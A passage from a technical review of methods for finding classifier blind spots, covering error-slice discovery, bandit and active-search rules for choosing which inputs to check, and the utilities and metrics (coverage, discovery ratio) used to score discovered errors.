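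To check a description, the researchers collected new photographs that matched it. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general. Among the 136 descriptions with enough matching photographs, 73% of those from Domino were correct, compared with 49% from PlaneSpot and 35% from the random collections. Only Domino's advantage over the random collections was statistically significant.

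PlaneSpot did better than Domino on planted blind spots in COCO but worse here. The difference between the two methods here is uncertain because there were so few participants, but the reversal is a reason to doubt that success with planted errors predicts success with natural ones.

Students' descriptions that fitted more of the photographs in a group were no more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% for the two methods overall. The three students who saw each group all described it the same way only a quarter of the time.

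Plumb and colleagues give an example of how a group of similar errors can mislead. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of zebras photographed with people. A method that seeks out errors may return only the other 10%, and a user who sees only these missed zebras will conclude that the model always fails on zebras photographed with people. Descriptive space partitioning largely avoids this problem because it forms its groups before anyone knows which answers are wrong, and the error rate in a random sample from a group estimates the error rate of the whole group.

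For methods that do select errors, the remedy is to check each description on new data. AdaVision lets people do this while they are still searching. *GH-ESD* (2025) builds a check into its method. It uses a language model to help propose hypotheses about where a vision model fails, then tests them statistically against the errors. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) offers a measure of coherence that needs no list of known blind spots. This measure would help compare methods on natural errors, but if coherence does not predict correctness, a high score cannot replace a check on new data.

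Stringham and colleagues tested whether descriptions of a model's failures help people. Twenty participants, recruited from language-technology doctoral students and their friends, judged whether they would trust a language model with each of 20 questions. They then read descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them became better at anticipating its failures. No control group judged the questions twice without the descriptions, so practice may explain part of the gain. On questions about machine learning, participants' accuracy fell from 50% to 8%, apparently because they applied descriptions to questions that did not fit them.

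### Grouping by behavior and by concept

*FailureScope* (2026) grouped 1,253 hard tasks for language models mainly by which of 18 models failed them. It reports that this organized the failures better than grouping the tasks by their text. When the failures were randomly reshuffled 1,000 times, keeping each model's failure rate the same, no reshuffling produced clusters as distinct as the real ones.

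The clusters were still only weakly separated, scoring 0.119 on a scale from −1 to 1, and one held 278 tasks before a further step split it. Some tasks are harder for every model, and the reshuffling removes that pattern too, so the test does not show that the clusters represent different kinds of failure. The approach also requires results from many other models on the same tasks.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses classifiers that first predict concepts a person can understand, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then derive the label from them. It groups the misclassified images by the predicted concepts that contributed most to the errors. On four image datasets with two known blind spots each, 78–100% of the ten most typical images in the best-matching group belonged to the blind spot. On the same classifiers, Domino scored 41–86% and k-means 5–21%.

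The k-means figure is a reason for caution about searches that group inputs before seeing any labels, as Bansal and Weld do with k-means. Such groups can still help. If a blind spot makes up 1% of all inputs but 10% of one group, queries in that group will find it ten times as often as queries drawn at random from all inputs.

Known blind spots may also be described too broadly. In a standard bird dataset, most land birds appear against land, so researchers treat land birds on water as the blind spot, but the classifier got about 80% of those right. Konforti and colleagues traced one group of errors to the classifier misjudging the birds as medium-sized, since about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. The background mattered in combination with size, which the label "land birds on water" leaves out.

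The method could expose this because people had annotated the images with 112 bird features as well as the background. In another test with handwritten digits, the researchers planted a bias involving red digits and added "red" to the list of concepts. Without that entry, the method could not have named red as the cause. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when the concepts are incomplete or noisy.

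## Deciding which group to check next

Grouping the inputs doesn't tell the searcher which groups contain errors. The only way to learn a group's error rate is to query it, and most queries in a group with few errors find nothing. But a searcher who drops every group with a poor start will soon drop one with many errors, because a group in which 30% of the answers are wrong will show no error in its first two queries about half the time.

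Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A player faces several machines with unknown average payoffs and can play only one at a time. In the search for unknown unknowns, each group is a machine and each query is a play. The reward is 1 if the oracle finds an error and 0 if it doesn't. The same choice arises in some searches through trees of language-model failures, covered in a later section.

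### The upper-confidence-bound rule

One common solution is to give extra credit to the groups that the searcher knows least about. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analyzed a simple rule of this kind, UCB1. It plays every machine once and then always plays the one with the highest index:

average payoff so far + √(2 ln *n* / *n*ᵢ)

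Here *n* is the total number of plays and *n*ᵢ is the number of plays of machine *i*. The second term, the exploration bonus, shrinks as the player tries a machine more often and grows slowly while the player plays other machines. The index is an upper confidence bound, a value that the machine's true average is unlikely to exceed. "Confidence" here refers to the searcher's uncertainty about a group's error rate, not the model's confidence in its answers.

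Suppose a searcher has made 12 queries in three groups:

| Group | Errors found | Error rate so far | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 in 4 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| B | 2 in 5 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| C | 2 in 3 | 0.67 | 1.29 | 1.95 |

The next query goes to group C. If that query and the one after it find no error, C will be at 2 in 5, the same as B.

In every row, the bonus is larger than the observed error rate. All three indexes are above 1, the highest possible error rate, so they are useless as bounds. A group D with one query and no errors would have had an index of 2.26, and the rule would have chosen it over C, whose index is 1.97. The bonus also shrinks slowly. After 1,000 queries in one group, that group's bonus would still be 0.12, which is higher than the error rate of many groups. With a small budget, the rule therefore samples the groups fairly evenly much of the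 time.

Auer and colleagues measured success by regret, the expected payoff that a player loses by not always playing the best machine. They proved that the regret of UCB1 grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays, and earlier work by Lai and Robbins had shown that no rule can do better in the long run. Their bound is

8 Σ (ln *n* / Δᵢ) + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δᵢ

where Δᵢ is the gap between the best machine's average and that of machine *i*, and the sums run over the machines that are not the best. For two groups with error rates of 30% and 10%, the bound after 1,000 queries is about 277 errors. But a searcher who spent all 1,000 queries in the worse group would lose only 200. The guarantee becomes useful at budgets far larger than most searches for errors can afford.

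Auer and colleagues also tested a version with a smaller bonus that depends on how much a machine's payoffs vary. For payoffs of 0 or 1, this bonus is at most about a third as large as the original. This version did substantially better in nearly all their experiments, although they could not prove a regret bound for it.

### Payoffs that change during the search

The analysis of UCB1 assumes that each machine's average payoff stays the same. The error rate in a group of stored inputs can change with each query, because the searcher has no reason to check the same input twice. If a group of ten inputs contains five errors, its error rate is 50%. After one query, the rate among the remaining nine is 44% if the query found an error and 56% if it did not.

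Lakkaraju and colleagues concluded that UCB1 was unsuitable and turned to rules for payoffs that change over time. One of these is discounted UCB. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) analyzed it along with a variant that uses only the most recent plays. Discounted UCB weights a result from *k* plays ago by γ^*k*, where γ is between 0 and 1, and computes both the average and the bonus from the weighted results. Setting γ = 1 gives UCB1.

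Garivier and Moulines considered payoffs that stay constant for a while and then jump at unknown times, such as the availability of a radio channel. They measured each rule's regret against a player who always knows which machine is currently best. No rule can keep this regret below the order of √*T* over *T* plays, and discounted UCB comes within a logarithmic factor of that limit.

The error rate of a group of stored inputs changes only when the searcher checks one of its members, and then only by a limited amount. Discounted UCB does not account for this. With γ = 0.5, ten queries in other groups reduce the weight of a group's latest result to about 0.001, even though nothing in that group has changed.

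The Bandit for Unknown Unknowns, the rule that Lakkaraju and colleagues propose, replaces γ with a discount based on the size of the group. At time *t*, the weight of a result from time *j* is

(inputs left in the group at time *t*) / (inputs left in the group at time *j*)

The weight is 1 if the searcher has not returned to the group since time *j*, and 0.5 if half of the inputs that were left at time *j* have since been checked. Like discounted UCB, the rule then adds a bonus to each group's weighted average, picks the group with the highest total and draws a random unchecked input from it. It has no discount factor for the user to set.

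### A test of the discount

In the earlier group of ten inputs with five errors, the first five queries might happen to find all five errors. The weights of the results would then be 5/9, 5/8, 5/7, 5/6 and 1. Without query costs, each result is 1, so the weighted average is 1 whatever the weights are. The rule therefore gives the group the highest possible score when it has no errors left.

The discount helps once the queries start to fail, because the weighted average falls faster than the plain one. After a sixth query, which finds a correct answer, the weighted average is 0.75 and the plain average is 0.83. After two more queries that find correct answers, the weighted average is 0.41, which is still too high, and the plain average is 0.63.

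However, this advantage depends on the order of the results. Suppose the one correct answer had come first and the five errors after it. The group would still have four inputs left and no errors among them, but the weighted average would be 0.89, further from the true error rate than the plain average of 0.83. Because the rule draws inputs at random from a group, every order of the same results is equally likely. Averaged over all orders, the weighted and plain averages are equal, but the weighted one varies more.

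So the order of the results contains no information about what is left in the group, and only the number of errors and the number of queries matter. Lakkaraju and colleagues are right that the error rate changes as the search proceeds, but that doesn't mean recent results are a better guide to it than old ones. Their discount is clearly better than one that also discounts a group's results while the group isn't being queried, but the case for preferring it to no discount at all is much weaker.

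The test case is also an unlucky one, since the chance of finding all five errors in the first five queries is 1 in 252. A searcher who didn't know how many errors the group contained would be right to continue. If they had started out thinking every number of errors from zero to ten was equally likely, then after five errors in a row they would put the chance of a sixth at 6/7.

The discount may instead help by raising the bonus. In the example, it lowers the group's effective number of queries from 5 to about 3.7, which raises the bonus by 16% if the logarithm in the formula stays the same. Groups the search has already used heavily therefore get a somewhat larger bonus, which may keep the search in productive groups for longer.

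### The experiments with the bandit

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the rule on the four datasets from the previous section. They searched among answers with confidence above 0.65, set the budget at 20% of those answers and averaged results for their own rule over 100 runs. The classifiers in the main experiments were decision trees. An appendix gives results for logistic regression, random forests, support vector machines and a neural network.

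Each query in these experiments had a payoff of 1 if it found an error and 0 if it didn't, minus 0.2 times the query's cost. The cost was 1 for every photograph, and ranged from 0 for the shortest text to 1 for the longest, since longer texts take longer to read. For photographs, the payoff was 0.8 for an error and −0.2 for a correct answer, so a search had a positive total payoff only if more than one query in five found an error.

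One set of comparisons gave every rule the same groups, so that only the choice among them differed. The competitors were:

- choosing a group at random
- always choosing the group with the best average so far
- doing the same but with an occasional random choice
- ordinary UCB and a variant for slowly changing payoffs
- the version of UCB that uses only recent plays
- discounted UCB with γ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8

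The Bandit for Unknown Unknowns had the lowest regret on the photographs, the film reviews, and the subjective and objective sentences. Discounted UCB with γ = 0.5 did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that discounted UCB is sensitive to γ, which a searcher would have to guess in advance, while their own rule has nothing to tune.

These values of γ were probably poor choices, though. Garivier and Moulines prove a bound with one part that grows as γ falls and another that grows as γ approaches 1. For ten abrupt changes in 1,000 plays, the two parts balance at a γ of roughly 0.9. With γ = 0.5, the weights of all past results add up to less than 2, so the rule gives hardly any weight to older results.

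With five or more groups, the printed formula at γ = 0.5 selects the groups in strict rotation, regardless of the oracle's answers. The group that has waited longest always has a bonus too large for any difference in error rates to outweigh. If the experiments used the formula as printed, a fixed rotation found errors slightly more profitably on the Amazon reviews than the new rule did.

There is some reason to doubt that they did. Rotation samples all the groups about equally, and so does choosing a group at random. Random choice was one of the competing methods, and it did not perform best. Bansal and Weld note that the original code was not public, so readers could not check. Either way, a comparison with γ close to 1 would have been a harder test of the new discount.

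The other set of comparisons tested the whole method, including the grouping, against four simpler ways to choose which inputs to check. One chose at random, and another chose the inputs the classifier was least confident about. The other two chose the inputs least similar to the classifier's training data, measured by the average distance to all training examples or by the distance to the nearest one. The whole method had lower regret than all four.

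The two similarity methods did worse than the bandit even though they had access to the training data and the bandit did not. They look for unusual inputs, which the classifier may still get right. An odd photograph of a white cat is far from the training data, but the color rule still classifies it correctly. A white dog may be close to the white cats in the training data, and that closeness misleads the classifier.

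A record of the search on the photographs shows that the bandit adjusted its choice of group based on what it found. It seldom returned to the white cats, where the model made few errors because its training data had included such cats. It often returned to the brown dogs. It also checked the white chihuahuas often at first, but stopped once it had checked every photograph in that small group.

These results are good evidence that a search using both grouping and feedback beats one using neither, but weaker evidence that this particular bandit rule matters. In a later trial with crowd workers, Vandenhof and Law found no large difference between choosing decision rules with a bandit algorithm and choosing them at random.

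### What cumulative regret can show

Lakkaraju and colleagues report their results as cumulative regret, the total payoff of an ideal policy minus that of the rule under test. The ideal policy picks the group with the highest expected payoff at every step. Computing regret requires having all the labels already, so someone running a real search can't use it to judge whether the search is going well.

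If the searcher never checks the same input twice, the regret eventually falls to zero. Suppose one group of ten inputs contains eight errors and another group of ten contains none. The ideal policy finds all eight errors within ten queries. A searcher who alternates between the groups finds four on average by then, so the regret is four. After 20 queries, both have checked every input and found the same eight errors, so the regret is zero.

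Bansal and Weld consider cumulative regret an inappropriate measure for this reason. Their objection is strongest when the budget covers most of the inputs. The experiments used a budget of 20% of the inputs, where a good and a bad rule can still differ widely, so the reported ranking is meaningful. But a small difference in regret may mean only that both rules have exhausted the same small groups.

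Regret also depends on the grouping. If the errors are spread evenly across the groups, every rule has an expected regret close to zero at the start, however few errors it finds. A low regret means that the rule chose well among the groups it had, but it does not measure how good those groups were. The number of errors found per query would have been a more informative measure of the search's value.

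### The Good-Turing bandit

A related problem arises when a source can produce the same find more than once. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) describes an example from power grid security. Grid operators want to know which of more than 100,000 possible faults could cause a collapse, but they have time to simulate only some of them. Several programs can propose faults at random, each with different tendencies. The task is to choose which program to run next so as to find as many different dangerous faults as possible.

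The choice between sources depends on each one's missing mass, the probability that its next proposal will be a dangerous fault nobody has seen yet. Bubeck and colleagues estimate it with a method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed. The method divides the number of dangerous faults that have come up exactly once by the number of draws from the source.

Suppose 20 draws from a source produced a dangerous fault eight times. Three faults came up once each, one came up twice and another came up three times. The success rate is 8/20, or 40%, but the estimated chance that the next draw produces a new dangerous fault counts only the faults seen exactly once, so it is 3/20, or 15%. As the source runs out of new faults, more of its faults are repeats and the estimate falls, even if the success rate stays at 40%. The rule, Good-UCB, adds an exploration bonus to this estimate and draws next from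 the source with the highest total.

The Bandit for Unknown Unknowns can't use this estimate directly. It never draws the same input twice, so it sees each error it finds only once, and the estimate equals the error rate. The idea fits better when people or programs submit inputs freely. It could also work with stored inputs if the searcher counted kinds of error instead of individual errors. A group whose 12 errors so far are all white dogs probably has few new kinds of error left to find, although its error rate may be high.

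Bubeck and colleagues prove two kinds of result, both assuming that each dangerous fault can come from only one source. The first kind limits how many fewer faults Good-UCB finds than a player who knows every source's missing mass. After *t* draws from *K* sources, the gap is at most of order √(*Kt* log *t*). The constants are large, and for seven sources and 10,000 draws the bound exceeds 10,000 faults, which is more than any player could find in that many draws.

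They themselves call this bound unsatisfactory because it suggests that the gap keeps growing, when it actually shrinks to zero, since any reasonable rule will eventually find everything. A player who makes a poor choice leaves the good opportunities for later. They call this the "restoring property" of the game. The regret in the search for unknown unknowns disappears for the same reason.

Their main result therefore concerns waiting time, the number of draws until the missing mass of every source is below some level λ. With high probability, Good-UCB takes only slightly longer than a player with perfect knowledge takes to reach a slightly lower level. The result is clearest for large sources, each with *N* equally likely items, of which a fraction *q*ᵢ are dangerous. As *N* grows, the number of draws that Good-UCB needs approaches the best possible value:

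*N* × Σ ln(*q*ᵢ/λ), summed over the sources with *q*ᵢ above λ

Taking the *K* sources in turn needs *N* × *K* × ln(*q*/λ) draws, where *q* is the largest of the fractions.

In one of their simulations, seven sources had dangerous fractions of 51.2%, 25.6%, 12.8%, 6.4%, 3.2%, 1.6% and 0.8%. With 1,000 items per source, the formulas imply that Good-UCB needs about 4,200 draws to bring every source down to 6.4%, while taking turns needs about 14,600. To reach 0.8%, Good-UCB needs about 14,600 draws and taking turns about 29,100. Good-UCB's advantage falls from a factor of 3.5 to a factor of 2 as the search becomes more thorough. It would have had no advantage if all seven fractions had been equal.

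The simulations are consistent with this. Good-UCB did clearly better than taking turns, even with sources of moderate size, but stayed well behind the player with perfect knowledge. It also beat taking turns in an artificial test that broke the theory's assumptions, in which the "dangerous" items were prime numbers and all five sources could produce the same ones. As with UCB1, the bonus that works well in practice is much smaller than the one the theory requires. Bubeck and colleagues set its size to 0.5 in the first simulation and to 0.1 or less in the second, while the proof of their first result requires about 4.2.

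### Active search

The bonus in upper-confidence-bound rules does not depend on how many queries are left. In the example with groups A to D, a searcher with one query left should choose group C, where two of three queries found errors. UCB1 would instead choose group D to gain information, even though no queries would remain in which to use it.

In *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012) study active search, in which a searcher tries to find as many members of a rare class (targets) as possible with a fixed number of queries. A statistical model gives each unchecked item a probability of being a target and updates these probabilities after every answer. The best policy picks the item that leads to the highest expected number of targets by the end of the search, assuming that all later choices are also the best possible.

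This policy can prefer an item that is less likely to be a target. Garnett and colleagues illustrate it with three items and two queries. Two of the items are either both targets, with probability 0.3, or both non-targets. The third is a target with probability 0.4, independently of the others. A greedy searcher checks the third item first and then one of the pair, and expects to find 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 targets. A searcher who looks ahead checks one of the pair first. If it is a target, the searcher checks the other, which is certain to be a target too. If not, the searcher checks the third item. The expected number of targets is then 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88.

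The linked pair is a small version of a blind spot, where one answer reveals something about all the similar inputs. Garnett and colleagues prove that for any two planning horizons, there are problems in which looking further ahead finds arbitrarily many times more targets.

Looking ahead takes a lot of computation because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of steps, roughly as (2*n*)^ℓ for *n* items and ℓ steps. On a collection of 38,079 research papers, Garnett and colleagues estimated that choosing a single query by looking four steps ahead would take about 30,500 years. They cut this to about 12 minutes by ruling out items that could not be the best choice.

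They used the same collection to test how much the extra planning helps. The targets were the 2,198 papers from one machine-learning conference, and each search began with one known target and made 500 queries. The probability that a paper was a target depended on its 50 nearest neighbors in a citation network. It was 0.1 for a paper with no checked neighbors and 2.1/4, or about 0.53, for a paper with three checked neighbors, two of them targets.

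| Method | Targets found in 500 queries |
|---|---|
| Random choice (expected) | 29 |
| Highest probability first | 167 |
| Looking two steps ahead | 180 |
| Looking three steps ahead | 187 |

Planning three steps ahead found 12% more targets than the greedy rule, but the greedy rule found nearly six times as many as random choice. Most of the gain came from knowing which papers were similar. If searches for unknown unknowns work the same way, improving the measure of similarity will help more than improving the rule for choosing the next query.

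*Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2017) proved that no policy whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best expected result on every problem. The proof constructs problems in which a small hidden set of items encodes the location of a large store of targets, and any such policy will almost certainly miss that set. Real blind spots are unlikely to be hidden this way, so fast policies may still perform well in practice.

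The same researchers also proposed a practical rule. It scores each candidate as if the searcher, after seeing its label, had to use the rest of the budget all at once on the most probable items. The score is the candidate's own probability plus the expected sum of those items' probabilities.

Suppose there are many isolated inputs, each with a 40% chance of being an error, and a cluster of five similar inputs with a 20% chance that all five are errors and an 80% chance that none is. With five queries left, an isolated input scores 0.4 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.0. An input from the cluster scores 0.2 for itself, plus 0.2 × 4 for the case where the other four are errors, plus 0.8 × 1.6 for the case where none is and the searcher goes back to the isolated inputs. That totals 2.28, so the rule picks the cluster first. With two queries left, the isolated input scores 0.8 and the cluster input 0.72, so the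 rule picks the isolated input. The rule explores less as queries run out, without any setting for the user to adjust.

*Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2018) summarizes this work and reports that the rule typically found significantly more targets than earlier methods in searches for drugs and materials. It also reports that, on some problems, choosing queries one at a time finds more targets than choosing them in batches of *b*, by a factor that grows in proportion to *b*. When a search relies on crowd workers, posting 100 inputs at once is faster than waiting for each answer, but it gives the algorithm far fewer chances to adjust its choices.

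Lakkaraju and colleagues did not compare their bandit with an active-search method, although that would have been a natural comparison. Active search plans using probabilities from a statistical model, so if the model links the wrong inputs, the plan will be wrong too. The bandit has the advantage of needing only the groups and the oracle's answers.

Both approaches, in the forms described so far, count every error as equally valuable, so neither gives the searcher a reason to leave a blind spot that still yields errors. In *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, Nguyen and Garnett (2022) divide the targets into several classes and make each further find in a class worth less than the one before, so the searcher gains more from a class with few finds. They prove that approximating the best policy is hard in this setting too, and offer a practical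 approximation that outperformed competing methods in several applications, including drug discovery.

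## What a discovered error is worth

The bandit rules in the previous section give every error the same payoff, less the cost of the query. This makes sense for someone who will deal with the errors one by one. A company that wants its advertisements off hateful pages gains about as much from blocking the hundredth page of one kind as from blocking the first page of another. But a hospital that has bought a diagnostic model wants to know when it can rely on it. After 20 misread scans with the same flaw, the hospital learns very little from the 21st.

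The hospital's search therefore needs a different utility, the score that a method gives a set of discoveries and tries to maximize. Bansal and Weld proposed one based on coverage, which measures how much of the input space lies close to an error already found. Later critics objected that counting errors and measuring coverage both give credit for errors that were to be expected given the model's confidence.

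### Coverage instead of counting

Bansal and Weld object to simply counting the errors found, for three reasons. A near-copy of a known error counts as much as the first error from a new blind spot. Five photographs of one white terrier count as much as photographs of five white dogs of different breeds, although the second set better shows how far the blind spot extends. An error on a very rare kind of input counts as much as one on a very common kind. Ipeirotis had noticed this last problem in the payments to crowd workers, and planned to pay more for errors that resembled many other pages.

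A bandit algorithm is more likely to find similar errors repeatedly, because once it has identified the group with the most errors, its best policy is to keep drawing from that group. Bansal and Weld show the first five errors that such a policy finds in the cat and dog photographs. Most are mackerel tabbies near what looks like a cage. Two or three would have been enough to suggest that the classifier associates cages with dogs.

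Their alternative borrows from research on where to place sensors. A thermometer gives information about the air around it, so a second one right beside it adds little. In the same way, they assume, an error shows how the classifier behaves on similar inputs. The utility of a set of discoveries is

*U* = Σ *c*ₓ × max sim(*x*, *q*)

The sum runs over all the inputs *x* in the search, and *c*ₓ is the classifier's confidence in its answer for *x*. The maximum is over the errors *q* found so far, so only the most similar error counts for each input. The similarity is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The utility is zero until the search finds an error.

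Suppose there are two blind spots of three inputs each. The classifier's confidence is 0.9 on all six inputs, and similarity is 0.9 between inputs in the same blind spot and 0 between inputs in different ones. The first error found adds 0.9 × 1 for itself and 0.9 × 0.9 for each of its two neighbors, or 2.52. A second error in the same blind spot raises only its own similarity to a discovered error, from 0.9 to 1, so it adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A first error in the other blind spot adds another 2.52. Counting errors would give each one a value of 1.

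The ratio between the two values is 28 to 1, so even a searcher who was certain of finding another error in the first blind spot would do better to try the second if the chance of an error there was above about 3.6%.

The formula also gives more value to errors in dense regions. An error with 100 neighbors at a similarity of 0.9 adds about 82 at this confidence, while an isolated one adds 0.9. However, the sum includes neighbors that the classifier gets right, so a misclassified photograph among 100 correctly classified ones also adds 82, although it reveals almost nothing about them. Predictions that the oracle confirms as correct add nothing, though Bansal and Weld acknowledge that they could help to mark the boundary of a blind spot.

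### The greedy search

Bansal and Weld prove that finding the set of queries with the highest coverage is intractable, even for a searcher who knows where all the errors are. But their utility is submodular, which means it has diminishing returns, so an error never adds more to a set of discoveries than it would to a subset of that set. The same searcher can therefore reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value by greedily choosing the error that adds most at each step.

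A real searcher doesn't know where the errors are, so the algorithm weighs each input's possible gain in coverage by its estimated chance of being an error. It divides the inputs into groups by confidence and features, and updates the estimate for a group after each query there:

(λ × initial estimate + errors found in the group) / (λ + queries in the group)

The initial estimate comes from the classifier's confidence, and λ sets how much evidence it takes to change that estimate. With λ = 2 and an initial estimate of 0.1, two errors in three queries raise the estimate to 2.2/5 = 0.44. If the groups match the blind spots in the example, another query in that group has an expected gain of 0.44 × 0.09 = 0.04. A query in the group not yet searched has an expected gain of 0.1 × 2.52 = 0.25, so the algorithm searches that group next. The 63% guarantee does not apply to this version, because the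 classifier may be right about any input queried, in which case the query adds nothing.

Bansal and Weld tested the algorithm on the four datasets from the earlier experiments. They compared its coverage utility with that of the bandit algorithm and of a greedy search given the location of every error.

| Data | Gain over the bandit | Share of the informed search's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective and objective sentences | 24% | 63% |
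| Film reviews | 43% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Cat and dog photographs | 46% | 48% |

The average in the last column is 60.9%. The informed search, which Bansal and Weld call an upper bound, is also greedy, and under the guarantee the best possible set could score up to 58% higher than the set it finds.

The gain over the bandit needs more caution, because Bansal and Weld wrote their own version of the bandit and scored it on coverage, which it was not built to achieve. They describe its poor result as expected. They did help it by letting it choose the input with the highest expected coverage within each group, which worked better than drawing one at random. But they report only utility, not the number of errors each method found, so a reader can't tell how many errors the coverage search missed by favoring variety.

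A more telling comparison is with a search that queries the least confident inputs above the threshold. Like the bandit, this search ignores coverage, yet it beat the bandit on coverage utility. In Bansal and Weld's experiments, the coverage search beat this least-confident search on all four datasets. That result matters most for whether the coverage search is worth its extra complexity, but a later experiment contradicted it.

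### The calibration objection

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, argue that both earlier utilities reward the wrong thing. If a searcher checks 100 answers with confidence of 0.65, the usual threshold, and finds 35 errors, the search has only confirmed that the confidence scores are accurate. A sensible user will already have planned for those errors, for example by having a person review such answers. Maurer and Bennette want the search to look for overconfidence instead, because users cannot plan for errors that occur more often than the confidence implies.

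Part of this objection is to such a low threshold, since few people would call errors at 0.95 confidence easy to anticipate. But the same reasoning applies at 0.95.

Their own utility takes its name from the problem of where to build warehouses so that they earn as much as possible and every customer has one nearby:

*W* = Σ ln(1/(1 − *c*_q)) − average distance from each input to the nearest error found

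The sum runs over the errors *q* that the search has found. An error at confidence 0.65 adds 1.05, one at 0.9 adds 2.30 and one at 0.99 adds 4.61. If the model is calibrated, finding an error at confidence *c* takes 1/(1 − *c*) queries on average, so an error at 0.99 takes 100. Maurer and Bennette take the logarithm of this number so that the search doesn't use its limited budget on extremely rare errors. Unlike the coverage formula, which credits the confidence of an error's neighbors, this one credits the confidence of the error itself.

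The second term encourages variety, but the strength of its effect depends on the units of distance. In the example with two blind spots, suppose the distance is 1 within a blind spot and 10 between them. After a first error, a second one in the same blind spot adds 2.47 and one in the other adds 6.97. If all the distances were ten times smaller, the gains would be 2.32 and 2.77, so the new blind spot would have only a small advantage. Maurer and Bennette suggest that users could rescale the two terms to suit their priorities.

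A logistic regression, fitted to the features and confidence scores of the inputs already checked, estimates each input's chance of being an error. It can pick up a pattern that runs across several groups. Until the search has found at least one error and one correct answer, the regression can't be fitted, and the estimate is one minus the confidence.

The logarithm partly defeats the purpose of the reward. The expected reward from a query is the chance of an error times the reward for finding one. For a calibrated model, that is 0.35 × 1.05 = 0.37 at a confidence of 0.65, but only 0.23 at 0.9 and 0.05 at 0.99. The reward therefore favors searching near the threshold even when the model is not overconfident there. An input at 0.95 would need an error rate of about 12%, two and a half times what its confidence implies, to match the expected reward of a calibrated one at 0.65. Without the logarithm,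 the expected reward for a calibrated model would be 1 at every confidence level, and only overconfidence would raise it.

### The standardized discovery ratio

Maurer and Bennette's measure of success is more persuasive than their utility. Medical statisticians compare the number of deaths among a hospital's patients with the number they would expect from how ill those patients were on arrival. The standardized discovery ratio does the same for errors:

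errors found / Σ (1 − *c*)

The sum runs over all the inputs the search has checked. If a searcher checks 100 answers at a confidence of 0.8, the expected number of errors is 20. Finding 30 gives a ratio of 1.5, meaning the search found 50% more errors than the model's confidence implied.

The ratio of errors found to errors expected can rank two searches in the opposite order from a count of errors found. A search that checks 50 answers at 0.65 confidence and finds 18 errors has a ratio of 1.03, while one that checks 50 answers at 0.95 and finds 10 has a ratio of 4. The ratio is unreliable when few errors are expected. In 50 answers at 0.99, a calibrated model makes 0.5 errors on average, so a single error gives a ratio of 2.

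Maurer and Bennette compared their method with the coverage search, the bandit and the search that takes the least confident inputs first. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs from each of the four datasets and gave each method 100 queries per sample. The table's confidence ranges, in which each model was most overconfident, come from a poster by Maurer and Bennette.

| Data | Most overconfident at | Discovery ratios |
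|---|---|---|
| Subjective and objective sentences | 0.65–0.80 | Similar for all four methods |
| Film reviews | 0.65–0.80 | Similar for all four methods |
| Amazon reviews | 0.85–1.00 | Usually highest for the new method |
| Cat and dog photographs | 0.75–0.95 | New method's median 1.2 times that of coverage, 1.6 times that of the other two |

The new method helped when the overconfidence lay well above the threshold, where simpler methods seldom searched. The advantage took a while to appear and varied from sample to sample, because the regression needs errors to learn from.

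Measured by their own utility, Maurer and Bennette's method usually beat the least-confident search on the Amazon reviews and the photographs, but it did slightly worse on the subjective and objective sentences. The 2018 paper describes the two methods as comparable on the film reviews, while in the 2019 conference version they report that the least-confident search was stronger on both sets of film sentences. They say the utility should behave this way, because the models for those two sets were most overconfident just above the threshold. That may be so, but the logarithm in this utility would make it favor the same region even for a calibrated model.

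### Conflicting results for the simplest search

A result in the same paper contradicts Bansal and Weld. Maurer and Bennette reran the coverage search on the published data and found that querying the least confident inputs achieved higher coverage utility on all four datasets, even though the coverage search was designed to maximize that measure.

The two experiments used the same data but differed in several ways.

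| | Bansal and Weld | Maurer and Bennette |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Test sets of up to 5,000 | 1,000 random samples of 1,000 from each test set |
| Queries | Apparently 50 | 100 |
| Photograph classifier | Two convolutional layers | Eight convolutional layers |
| Higher coverage utility | Coverage search | Least-confident search |

The rerun is better protected against chance, which matters because a greedy search can depend heavily on its first few finds. Maurer and Bennette report medians and 90% bands over 1,000 samples, while Bansal and Weld do not describe repeating their searches on different samples.

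The width of the similarity function may matter even more, and neither paper gives it. If the function is so narrow that each error covers only itself, an error made with confidence 0.65 adds 0.65 to the utility and one made with confidence 0.95 adds 0.95. In a calibrated model, though, errors are seven times as common at 0.65 as at 0.95, so the utility depends mostly on how many errors a search finds. With a wider function, the number of errors matters less and their location matters more. The two experiments also represented the inputs differently, so even the same width could have produced different results.

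The share of inputs checked also differs. Maurer and Bennette's searches checked a tenth of each sample. A search that checks that many inputs and finds many errors will probably have found some in most regions, even if it wasn't designed to. Maurer and Bennette's similar explanation is that inputs with similar confidence need not lie close together, so a search can reach many regions by collecting easy errors near the threshold.

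Another possible cause is the search rule. Bansal and Weld weight a query's gain by the chance that the queried input is wrong, but the formula Maurer and Bennette print for the coverage search uses the chance that the covered input is wrong. If their program followed that formula, they tested a somewhat different method.

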